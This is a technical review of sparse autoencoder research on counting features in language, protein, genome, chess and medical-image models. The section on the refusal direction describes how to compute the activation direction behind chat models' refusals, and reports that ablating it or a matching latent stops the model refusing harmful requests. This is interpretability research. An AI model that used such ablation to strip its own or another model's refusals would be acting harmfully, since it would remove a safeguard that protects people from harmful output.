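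Experiments on much smaller image classifiers support this. Bereska and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, and then trained versions to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the pictures. This training could double the effective number of features when a network had to distinguish only two classes, but could reduce it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. The effective number for the same kind of picture therefore depends on the number of classes, the training and the network's width, even when the counting method is the same.

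Counts for images and text are hard to compare because their units of input differ. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, whereas DINOv2 divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 square patches and produces an activation for each. A million tokens of prose is about ten novels, but a million patches come from about 3,900 pictures. Neighbouring patches often show the same sky or wall, so the image sample also contains far fewer independent observations. Bereska and colleagues treated each position in a picture as a separate sample in some networks, but in a dictionary for image embeddings, the whole picture would be one sample.

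This choice changes all three measures. For instance, a concept that appears in one photograph in 10,000 and covers two patches there has a frequency of one in 10,000 per picture but about one in 1.3 million per patch. A rule that includes features above one in a million would count it if frequency is measured per picture but not if it is measured per patch. It isn't obvious how many patches should be treated as equivalent to one word. An experimenter could match the amount of data in bits, the number of whole documents and pictures, or the model's skill at some shared task, and each might give a different ranking. Even within text, equal numbers of tokens can mean unequal amounts of content, because tokenizers often break code and less common languages into shorter pieces.

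### What the training of models suggests

How prediction loss falls as a model grows gives indirect evidence about a domain without requiring a dictionary. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws for text, images, video and mathematics problems. The best model size depended on compute in nearly the same way in every domain. The exponent for how fast loss fell with model size varied much more. It was about 0.07 for text, 0.13 for 32-by-32-pixel images and 0.24 for 8-by-8-pixel images.

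If this exponent equals a, as Michaud and colleagues speculate, a model would need about 210 times as many features to halve the missing tail of rare features for the larger pictures, 18 times as many for the smaller pictures, and 20,000 times as many for text. Images would then have far fewer rare features than text, at least at these tiny resolutions.

The ranking depends on how the researchers fitted the curves. The fits for images included a constant floor, which makes the exponent larger, as it does with sparse autoencoders. The fit for text had no floor. When the Chinchilla study included one for text, its exponent was 0.34, higher than either figure for images. Havrilla and Liao found that loss fell faster for children's stories and database code, which would be consistent with a shorter tail in narrower domains, but they explain it by intrinsic dimension instead.

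More recent work on code and compressibility is also inconclusive. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024), Rohan Pandey trained models on artificial languages of varying complexity. When text was harder to compress with the program gzip, it was better to use extra compute for more data than for more parameters. Source code usually compresses well, so by this rule it should favour larger models. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports the opposite. In 117 training runs with models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, code needed substantially more data per parameter than ordinary language did. If parameters mainly store features, the earlier result would suggest that code has many features for the amount of data it offers, while the later result would suggest that it has few. Compressibility can't be used to decide between them, because a file of random characters is nearly impossible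 to compress but contains almost nothing for a model to represent.

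## Dictionaries trained on a single domain

A dictionary trained on general text divides its latents among all the subjects in that text, so a small subject gets few of them. To study one domain, an experimenter can train the dictionary only on activations from that domain's text, without changing the model. Templeton and colleagues' rule for Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a general dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including an enzyme named once per billion tokens. If the enzyme occurs once per 100,000 tokens of biochemistry text, a dictionary trained on that text should need only about 100,000 for the same chance.

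The saving applies only to rare, specialised features. Biochemistry papers also contain commas, negations and plural nouns, and the new dictionary has to represent those again. The rule comes from a general training mixture, and nobody seems to have checked whether it holds within a single domain.

### Three recipes

The most direct recipe is to train a dictionary from scratch on the domain's text. The second is fine-tuning, which starts from a general dictionary's weights and continues training on the domain. The third keeps the general dictionary frozen and trains a second, small one on its reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. The small dictionary takes the original activation as input and estimates the error as

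ê = D′σ(U′h + b′)

and the final reconstruction is ĥ + ê. There is no constant offset, so the small dictionary adds nothing when none of its latents is active.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) compared the second and third recipes. They trained a general dictionary on educational web pages for one layer of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, then adapted it to several domains, using a billion tokens from each. Each residual dictionary had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. The table gives the share of variance explained.

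| Text | General dictionary | With residual dictionary | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% | 84% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% | 83% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| General web text | 72% | 72% | 45–52% |

Fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction in every domain and used fewer active latents, but the resulting dictionary performed badly on general text. That may not matter to someone who only wants to study one domain, such as chemistry.

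The fine-tuned dictionary is hard to use for counting features, though. The team added the 1,024 latents that had changed most during fine-tuning to the original dictionary, which recovered only 6% to 13% of the improvement. Some of the shortfall probably arose because the old and new versions of a latent duplicate each other. Still, fine-tuning seems to work largely by slightly adjusting many existing latents, and an experimenter can't count those adjustments as new features.

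The residual latents look more like additions, because their directions were less similar to those in the general dictionary. For one latent about hydrogen chemistry, the three closest general latents included one for personal relationships. But the experimenters chose the number 1,024 and did not vary it, so it is not an estimate of how many chemistry features were missing.

The size of the gap also depends on the general dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues applied the same method to a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, which appeared to be missing far less of Russian than the other dictionary. It explained 66% of the variance on Russian text without the extra latents and 71% with them.

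### The medical-text study

The best-known argument for training from scratch is *Resurrecting the Salmon*, in which Charles O'Neill, Mudith Jayasekara and Max Kirkby trained dictionaries on medical questions and answers. They combined six public collections into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exams. They put every example into the same layout, partly so that the dictionaries would not use latents to represent formatting differences.

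The JumpReLU dictionaries were all trained on 49 million tokens, at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 models. For the model with 2 billion parameters, the dictionaries had 2^14 (16,384) or 2^16 latents, with a target of 20 active at a time. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the widths were every power of two from 2^14 to 2^20 (about a million), and the target rose from 20 to about 650 as the width grew.

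On the same medical text, the new dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries at every sparsity level, and they preserved the model's predictions better. A linear map from the activations also predicted less of the new dictionaries' remaining error.

The latents also looked more medical. O'Neill and colleagues list some for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and fractures of the femur, while their list from Gemma Scope includes latents for the articles "a" and "an" and the word "often". The descriptions in both lists predicted activity with scores above 0.9 out of 1, so the lists differ in subject rather than in how easy the latents are to describe. However, these are selected examples, and the automatic scoring skipped any latent with fewer than 250 activating examples in 49 million tokens, which excludes most of the rare concepts a specialised dictionary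 is supposed to find.

### Narrow text or familiar text

The improvement has two possible explanations. Medical text might need fewer features than general text, so a dictionary of a given width covers it better. Or any dictionary might do better on the kind of text it was trained on, which would have put Gemma Scope at a disadvantage, because O'Neill and colleagues tested it on text unlike most of its training data.

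Testing each dictionary on the other's text can separate these. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents with identical settings, each on 400 million tokens, one from a large collection of chatbot conversations and the other from the Pile.

| Dictionary trained on | Variance explained on chats | Active latents | Variance explained on the Pile | Active latents |
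|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

Each dictionary had an advantage of about six percentage points on its own kind of text, and the chat dictionary did only slightly better on chats than the Pile dictionary did on the Pile. Familiarity with the text therefore explains nearly all of the difference here. But chats cover many subjects, so this is a weak test of the effect of narrowness.

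Koriagin and colleagues made a stricter comparison in their scaling study, training separate dictionaries on mathematical text, Python code and general web text. All three had 32,000 latents, 32 active at a time, and trained on 640 million tokens from the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When each was tested on its own kind of text, the maths dictionary explained 66.7% of the variance, the web dictionary 68.0% and the Python dictionary 71.6%. The maths dictionary therefore covered its domain no better than the web dictionary covered general web text, while the Python dictionary did slightly better.

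These shares can't be converted into feature counts, because each is relative to the variance within its own domain, and a narrow domain may have less variance. There was also only one run per setting. But the results make it doubtful that the medical dictionaries did well because medicine is a small subject. Most of their advantage over Gemma Scope probably came from being trained on text similar to the test questions, and some of that came from the shared exam layout. One could measure the layout's effect by training a dictionary on history or law questions in the same layout and testing it on the medical ones.

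Unfamiliar text can also distort counts of active latents. In the table above, the Pile dictionary used 75 latents per token on chats and the chat dictionary only 57, although the model was the same. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a general pattern in which inputs unlike the training data activate more latents and often have a higher reconstruction error. An experimenter who applies a general dictionary to an obscure domain could therefore overestimate how many features the domain requires.

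### Whether the medical dictionaries were complete

O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that dictionaries of reasonable size "can truly learn all required features" for a domain. If that were right, medicine would require at most about a million features, and perhaps far fewer.

They base this on the small amount of linear and nonlinear error that remains. But in their own results, the nonlinear share of the error is higher for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope, and missing features may account for part of it.

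The drop in linearly predictable error is also weaker evidence than it seems. If missing features cause all the error and are spread evenly over the dimensions, the fraction of the error that a linear map predicts equals the fraction of the variance those features account for. Reducing that fraction of the variance from 30% to 15% therefore also reduces the predictable fraction of the error from 30% to 15%. A dictionary that reconstructs better will thus appear to have less linearly predictable error than a worse one, even if missing features cause all the error in both.

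To show that medicine's features had run out, the team would have needed to widen the dictionaries while keeping everything else fixed. They raised the sparsity target along with the width, and more active latents improve reconstruction on their own. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a sense of how much:

| Active latents | Error with 2^14 latents | Error with 2^20 latents |
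|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 39% |
| 650 | 35% | 21% |

Raising the number of active latents from 20 to 650 reduces the error more than making the dictionary 64 times as wide. The figures for Gemma would differ, but the medical results can't show how much of the improvement came from width, or whether widening the dictionary had stopped reducing the error. The comparison with Gemma Scope doesn't have this problem because the team made it at similar sparsities.

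The amount of text needed is another obstacle. In Koriagin and colleagues' scaling study, the number of different activations a dictionary needed grew roughly in proportion to its width. At that rate, a million latents would need more than a billion activations, over 25 times as many as the medical dictionaries had. It isn't clear that a narrow domain needs fewer, since with 32,000 latents, 40 million activations were enough for Python and for web text, while maths needed 80 million.

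By this standard, the medical collection was large enough for perhaps 32,000 latents. A feature that occurs once per 50 million tokens of medical text would have had a 38% chance of never appearing in the training data. O'Neill and colleagues propose training on more than 2 billion medical tokens to get finer features, which seems inconsistent with the idea that they already have all the features medicine requires.

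The paper describes no held-out test text either, and training used nearly all of the collection. The widest dictionaries had only about 47 training tokens per latent, so some of the variance they explain could reflect memorised questions, an advantage Gemma Scope did not have. Wide dictionaries trained on little data are also unlikely to be reproducible. In an example from general text, Ghosh and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens had a latent for cancer and other medical topics, but its best match in a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens responded to mathematical expressions and code snippets.

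The uniform layout of these exam questions also limits the conclusion. Even a complete list of their features might omit many that a model needs for clinical notes or research papers, such as features for a nurse's handwritten abbreviations or the structure of a drug trial. Nobody appears to have tested the dictionaries on such text.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the closest test from that year, studied medical search. It trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from one medical dataset and tested them on others. With at most 256 active latents, the narrowest dictionary did at least as well as wider ones on every dataset. The score measures how well a search system ranks documents, and a dictionary could rank them well without features for rare details, so the result doesn't show that medicine needs few features.

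The authors also have a commercial interest. The paper gives their affiliation as Parsed, a London company, and the AI company Baseten's web page about *Resurrecting the Salmon* lists them as Baseten staff. That page describes the method as "domain-robust" and as a strategy for safeguarding medical text, although the study covers one domain and tests no safeguards. The paper's discussion also cites steering experiments, but the paper reports no results from them. None of this makes the reconstruction figures wrong, and others could check them because the dataset is public. However, there appears to be no published replication, and until there is one, these problems are a reason to put less weight on the broader claims.

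At the same width and sparsity, a dictionary trained on medical exam questions still describes activations on such questions better than a general dictionary does, a useful but modest result.

### Finding training text for a rare subject

Many subjects have no ready-made collection of text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text on the subject and search a large body of general text for similar passages. They then fine-tune a general dictionary on those passages and call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder.

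Their physics experiment started with a sample of 9,200 tokens from research papers and used it to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared several search methods. BM25 finds passages that share words with the sample, giving more weight to unusual words. Dense retrieval compares embeddings, so it can find relevant passages that use different vocabulary. They also tried reordering the results with TracIn, which multiplies two gradients of the dictionary's loss, one for the passage and one for the sample. A large positive product means a training step on the passage should also reduce the loss on the sample.

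The team tested the resulting dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, by putting their reconstructions into Google's Gemma 2B and measuring how well it predicted physics text. All the search methods gave better results than fine-tuning on unselected web text. TracIn did best, but only slightly better than dense retrieval alone. BM25 did poorly on physics questions written as instructions, which were unlike the original sample.

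Repeated training on the sample itself improved results on research papers but worsened them on the instructions. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that the dictionary overfitted to the structure of the papers. A dictionary trained on 195,000 exam questions in one layout could easily overfit in the same way.

They also changed the loss function to favour rare concepts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a batch of inputs, so a dictionary can neglect an unusual input at little cost. The tilted loss for a batch of M inputs with losses L₁ to L_M is

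(1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_M)) / M]

where t sets how much the worst inputs count. As t approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss.

For example, suppose four inputs have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, for an average of 2. With t = 1, the tilted loss is 3.67, and the worst input has 95% of the influence on the next training step instead of 25%. With t = 10, the tilted loss is 4.86.

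Training with a large t in the tilted loss produced dictionaries whose directions covered more of the rare words in physics papers. It also made latents broader, and descriptions of the latents predicted their activity better. Specialised dictionaries trained with the ordinary loss were no easier to describe than the general one. Since the tilted loss encourages latents that combine several concepts, two dictionaries of the same width could divide the same subject into different numbers of features just because their training used different values of t.

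The most practical test used a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it had learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the group for which the classifier did worst. They report 88.5% accuracy with the dictionary trained on a single domain, compared with 76.0% with the general dictionary.

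The gain nearly disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, with accuracies of 89.0% for the general dictionary and 89.5% for the specialised one. They also used labelled examples without the gender bias to choose how many latents to remove, and such labels may not exist in practice.

In the specialised dictionary, 908 latents activated above a fixed threshold, compared with 602 in the general one. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents per layer component and described the same model, so fine-tuning the dictionary on 8 million tokens
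raised the apparent number of relevant features by about half.

### The refusal direction

Refusal in chat models is a rare case where researchers know a direction that a dictionary ought to contain. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model declines harmful requests. Experimenters find this direction by averaging the activations at the end of many harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model comply.

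Kissane and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in their two dictionaries for Qwen. The one trained on chats had a single latent that approximated this direction better than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary combined. That latent activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Removing its direction from the model prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the measured refusal direction. The closest latent in the Pile dictionary activated on harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred, and removing it prevented refusals less effectively.

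The likely reason is that the Pile contains plenty of text about violence but few requests for help with it, so a separate latent for such requests would add little to a dictionary of 32,768 latents. More text from the Pile might not have helped much, since even a dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of instructions, without the chatbots' replies, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did with 400 million.

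The team also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations for chats captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile.

Later work suggests that general dictionaries contain more of the features a domain needs than this implies. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 65,536 latents, trained on 2 billion tokens of general text for base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Applying them to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base models to the chat models added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen 2.5 dictionaries barely got worse, perhaps because Qwen's original training text included many conversations.

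In Gemma 2 2B, a combination of the 64 general latents whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless instructions had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction. Removing this combination still disabled refusals as thoroughly as removing the refusal direction itself, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

Galichin and colleagues infer that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, instead of creating new ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a general dictionary can hold the pieces of a concept without having a latent for the whole. However, this makes features hard to count. Refusal takes up one latent in a dictionary trained on chats and dozens in a dictionary trained on general text, and the models and widths differ too much to tell how many features refusal involves.

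A dictionary's existing latents seem to work reasonably well outside its training domain. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a dictionary trained on chats with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and uses its latents to label properties of other kinds of text. The labels were about as accurate across domains. An experimenter could therefore reuse many general latents and add new ones only for what is missing, as the residual recipe does.

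## Whether specialised models are cheaper to interpret

A dictionary trained on one domain still describes a model that handles many domains. Other models handle only one domain, such as protein sequences, DNA, chess games or Python code. If such a model represents far fewer features than a general one, it might be feasible to list them all. That depends on how much of the work of interpretation comes from the number of features, and on whether specialised models do have fewer.

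### The cost of each step

Interpreting a model means training a dictionary, describing its latents, checking the descriptions and tracing how features combine to produce an output.

Margetis (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimates that training one dictionary on tens of billions of activations takes 500 to 3,000 GPU hours. At the March 2026 rental prices Margetis gives for an Nvidia A100, $2 to $4 an hour, that costs $1,000 to $12,000.

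For a large model, having fewer features would barely reduce the compute needed to train a dictionary on its activations, because most of that compute goes to running the model. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, and training a dictionary of width N on n-dimensional activations adds about 12nN. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Running the model up to that layer takes about 11 billion operations per token and training the dictionary takes 1.6 billion, so halving the number of latents would save only about 6%. Above roughly 230,000 latents, training the dictionary takes more compute than running the model, and the total grows about as N² because wider dictionaries also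 need more activations.

A small model saves far more compute. A protein model with 8 million parameters and a dictionary of 10,240 latents needs about 55 million operations per token, less than 0.5% of what Evo 2 needs.

The cost of describing latents, by contrast, is proportional to their number. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, automated this step for a protein model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude described each latent using data on 40 proteins that activated it to different degrees. To test the description, Claude then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. If both steps together take 10,000 tokens at $2 per million, they cost 2 cents per latent. A specialist who spends ten minutes on each latent at $120 an hour would cost $20 per latent. These figures are assumptions, but the difference is a thousandfold, so even large errors would leave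 the automated method much cheaper.

| Latents | Automatic description and check | Specialist review | Possible pairs between two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200 | $200,000 | 100 million |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $2 million | 10 billion |
| 1 million | $20,000 | $20 million | 1 trillion |
| 12 million | $240,000 | $240 million | 144 trillion |

Training a dictionary of 10,000 latents would cost $3,000 if it took 1,000 GPU hours at $3 an hour, and describing the latents automatically would cost another $200. Specialist review would cost more than 60 times as much as both together. Having fewer features therefore saves a lot of money mainly when people have to examine the latents themselves.

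Specialised domains are also where people are most likely to have to interpret latents by hand. Margetis writes that medical dictionaries currently depend on physicians, who may disagree. Given a latent that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", one physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". A study of small antibody fragments, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, reports that interpreting latents still relies heavily on manual expert analysis.

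Having fewer features could help most with tracing. If each of two layers has N features, there are N² possible connections between them, so a model with a tenth as many features has a hundredth as many connections to consider. This matters for mapping the whole model, but a researcher explaining a single output needs only the features active at the time. If 64 are active in each layer, there are 4,096 pairs to consider per token, however many features the model has in total.

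### Checking protein models against a database

Biologists have already catalogued many properties of proteins, so researchers interpreting a protein model have a list of concepts to look for. Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed annotations, to check dictionaries for the protein model ESM-2, which treats each amino acid as a token. The version they studied has 8 million parameters and six layers with 320 dimensions each, and each dictionary had 10,240 latents.

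They counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 score exceeded 0.5. This score combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combined precision measured by amino acid with recall measured by region, so a latent could get full credit for a region by activating on one amino acid in it. One latent activated on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase region, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall by amino acid was 0.011, which would give an F1 score of 0.02 with perfect precision. With recall measured by region, its recall and F1 score were both 1.

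In ESM-2's best layer, 2,548 latents (25%) matched a biological concept, and together they covered 143 of the 433 concepts tested. The model's own neurons had at most 46 matches in any layer. The latents' matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new dictionaries, hundreds of latents still responded to particular amino acids, but none matched a biological concept.

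These results don't give a count of features. There were about 18 matching latents for every concept found. Some may be duplicates, but others respond to different parts of the same structure. For example, three latents respond to different parts of the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes.

Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20% of latents across the layers, but the rest aren't necessarily meaningless. When Claude described 1,200 randomly selected latents, its predictions of their activity had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real values. How well a latent matched Swiss-Prot had almost no bearing on how well Claude could describe it. An apparent false positive can also be a missing label in the database. One latent for a short pattern called the Nudix box activated on a protein that Swiss-Prot hadn't labelled with it, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was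 there.

Rare features are harder to check. Simon and Zou kept only concepts that occurred in more than 10 regions or 1,500 amino acids across 25,000 proteins. If many protein features are rare, as a power law of frequencies would imply, their list of concepts leaves out most of the rare ones.

Model size affects how many concepts a dictionary captures, even within the same domain. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two versions of ESM-2 using dictionaries of 20,480 latents, with 100 active at a time. The dictionary for the 3-billion-parameter version had latents for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, while those for the 8-million-parameter version had latents for only 72 or 95, depending on the type of dictionary. A small protein model therefore seems to take less work to catalogue partly because it represents less about proteins.

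These figures also differ from Simon and Zou's. Their dictionary for the 8-million-parameter version was half as wide but covered 143 concepts. One likely reason is that they trained 20 dictionaries for each layer and picked the one that best matched the database. The number of known concepts found in a model depends on such choices as well as on the domain.

The amount of computation needed to interpret a model matters less once someone has done it and shared the results. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for ESMC-6B, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters. The latents' activations on 6.8 billion proteins can be downloaded, so other biologists can skip both training and running the model.

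### Genomes and board games

A model with a small vocabulary can still represent many features. Evo 2 reads DNA one letter at a time and has few tokens beyond A, C, G and T. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the model's training data contained 9 trillion base pairs. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes latents for protein-coding regions, the shapes those proteins fold into, and DNA that came from viruses.

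Researchers found latents for some known concepts by picking a known type of DNA and searching for the latents most active on it. This does not show what share of the 32,768 latents have a known meaning. Those without one may be hard to describe because, as Goodfire points out, even experts struggle to read DNA directly.

A later test suggests that the best-known examples also need checking. One Evo 2 latent responds to prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the latent marked them clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active outside them. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. A description based on a few clear examples could easily have missed this inconsistency.

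Board games provide the most complete ground truth for checking latents, because a computer can work out the position of every piece after every move. An experimenter can therefore test a latent for "white knight on f3" without asking an expert. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses models trained on lists of chess and Othello moves. The chess model trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear classifier can read the board from its activations.

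Chess researchers also have lists of higher-level concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Maia-2, a model that imitates players of different strengths, and measures how well the best latent identifies each of 93 labelled concepts. *Chessformer* (2026) trains 8,192 features on the related model MAIA-3 and shows the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the features are in arbitrary order. *Chessformer* calls the features highly interpretable. This sample is better evidence than chosen examples would be, but people still judged it by eye.

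Even in chess, the list of known concepts is incomplete. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites research on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, that found machine-specific concepts people could then learn. Checking AlphaZero only against chess textbooks would have missed them.

A narrow domain can also be hard to interpret because many features are active at once, as in Othello. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in some late parts of an Othello model, the average number of active latents approached 128, the same as the number of dimensions. This is probably because the model has to track all 64 squares of the board at once. A dictionary offers no advantage at that density, since any 128 perpendicular directions could rebuild the activations just as sparsely.

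The true value of k may be lower, because the researchers doubted that their training method was optimal. But a domain with few features in total can still have many active at once, which makes each output harder to trace. With 128 features active in each of two layers, there are 16,384 cross-layer pairs to consider per token, four times as many as with 64.

### A biomedical model and a general one on the same images

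None of these protein, genome or chess comparisons includes a general model, so they can't show whether specialisation made the models easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing BiomedParse, a biomedical image model, with DINOv3, a general one. Unlike the medical-text study, which specialised only the dictionary, this comparison changed the model.

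They ran both models on the same 909,873 image slices from CT and MRI scans. For each model, they trained dictionaries with the same 32 combinations of width and sparsity, up to a width of 8,192. They repeated this with an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89–94% | 65–84% | 59–92% |
| Score for responding to specific organs | 0.04–0.39 | 0.36–0.71 | 0.04–0.20 |
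| Descriptions matched correctly, out of 100 | 70 | 83 | not tested |

The dictionaries reconstructed the biomedical model better, but this is weak evidence that it has fewer features, because they sometimes reconstructed the random model nearly as well.

The general model's latents were easier to interpret. The organ score measures how consistently a latent's most activating images show the same few organs, averaged over the ten best latents in each dictionary. For the last row of the table, a language model wrote a description of each of the 100 highest-scoring latents. A second copy was given the images and had to pick the right description out of five. Wesp and colleagues conclude that the richness of a model's representations matters more than how closely its training matches the domain.

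One pair of models is not enough to support that conclusion. BiomedParse and DINOv3 differ in design and training method as well as in training data, and any of these could explain the gap. The dictionaries behind the 70 and the 83 also had different sparsities, with up to 160 active latents for BiomedParse and 40 for DINOv3. The scans excluded disease, where a biomedical model might be expected to have the more useful features. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on medical images and one on general images, and use the same dictionary settings for both.

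The study also reports how many latents are coherent, and the biomedical model did slightly better. A latent passed the test if its ten most activating images had more organs in common than random sets of ten images did on average. At the finest level of the chosen dictionaries, 2,610 of 3,682 latents (71%) passed for BiomedParse and 2,361 of 3,577 (66%) for DINOv3. But a meaningless latent would pass about half the time. If every meaningful latent passed, about 42% of the BiomedParse latents and 32% of the DINOv3 latents would be meaningful.

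Even those figures may be too high. Each scan supplied about 490 slices, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs, so a latent that responded to one patient's scan for an irrelevant reason could still look coherent.

The table below compares the main specialised models.

| Model | Size | Dictionary width | Match with known concepts | General model compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, small (proteins) | 8 million parameters | 10,240 per layer | Up to 25% of latents | No |
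| ESM-2, large (proteins) | 3 billion parameters | 20,480 | At most 13% of latents | No |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 7 billion parameters | 32,768 | Selected examples only | No |
| Maia-2 (chess) | 2 transformer blocks | 16,384 | Tested on 93 concepts | No |
| BiomedParse (medical images) | 1,536-dimensional embeddings | 8,192 | 71% of latents at the finest level, on an easy test | Yes, DINOv3 |

The percentages can't rank the domains, because each depends on a different list of concepts and a different standard for a match.

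### General features in specialised models

Developers make many specialised models by further training a general model on a single domain, which can leave most of its general features in place.

MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma, seems to keep most of the general model's features. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied a dictionary trained on the general Gemma model to MedGemma's activations. It left only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, with about 77 latents active per token. That is suspiciously low, since dictionaries usually miss 20% or more, and a few very large activations may account for most of the variance. Still, a dictionary trained only on the general model could hardly have fit this well if medical training had replaced most of the general features.

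*RumiFold* (2026) turns Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B into a model that predicts how proteins fold. The developers used low-rank adaptation, so the original weights did not change. They then studied the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens. In all eight versions they examined, the same ten heads linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein. In the original Qwen, seven of those ten linked a word to an earlier copy of the same word.

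When the developers switched off these seven heads, the model's average error on questions about distances within a protein rose from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms. Switching off seven random heads from the same layers made no difference. So heads that originally matched repeated words had become part of how the model handles protein structure. The model also kept much of its general knowledge, although its score on the MMLU exam fell by 14 percentage points, so a full account of it would have to cover text as well as proteins.

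Training a model from scratch on one domain avoids inherited features, but the result still depends on how the model is trained. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes 64 small image models trained on traffic signs. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, had more influence on their dictionaries than any other setting. The dictionaries kept using the same small set of latents when weight decay was below about 0.01, and used a diverse set when it was higher. Changing this one setting might therefore greatly change the number of latents counted, even though the domain is the same.

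### Models with fewer connections

Developers can also make a model easier to interpret by restricting its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

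The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while still reaching a set accuracy, freezing each removed part at its average activation. The remaining nodes (such as neurons) and edges (the nonzero weights between them) formed the circuit. At the same prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense ones.

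The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the whole model, so the team thinks someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

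Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken in a long list. The team predicted that the model would then treat a nested list as a single list, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a latent.

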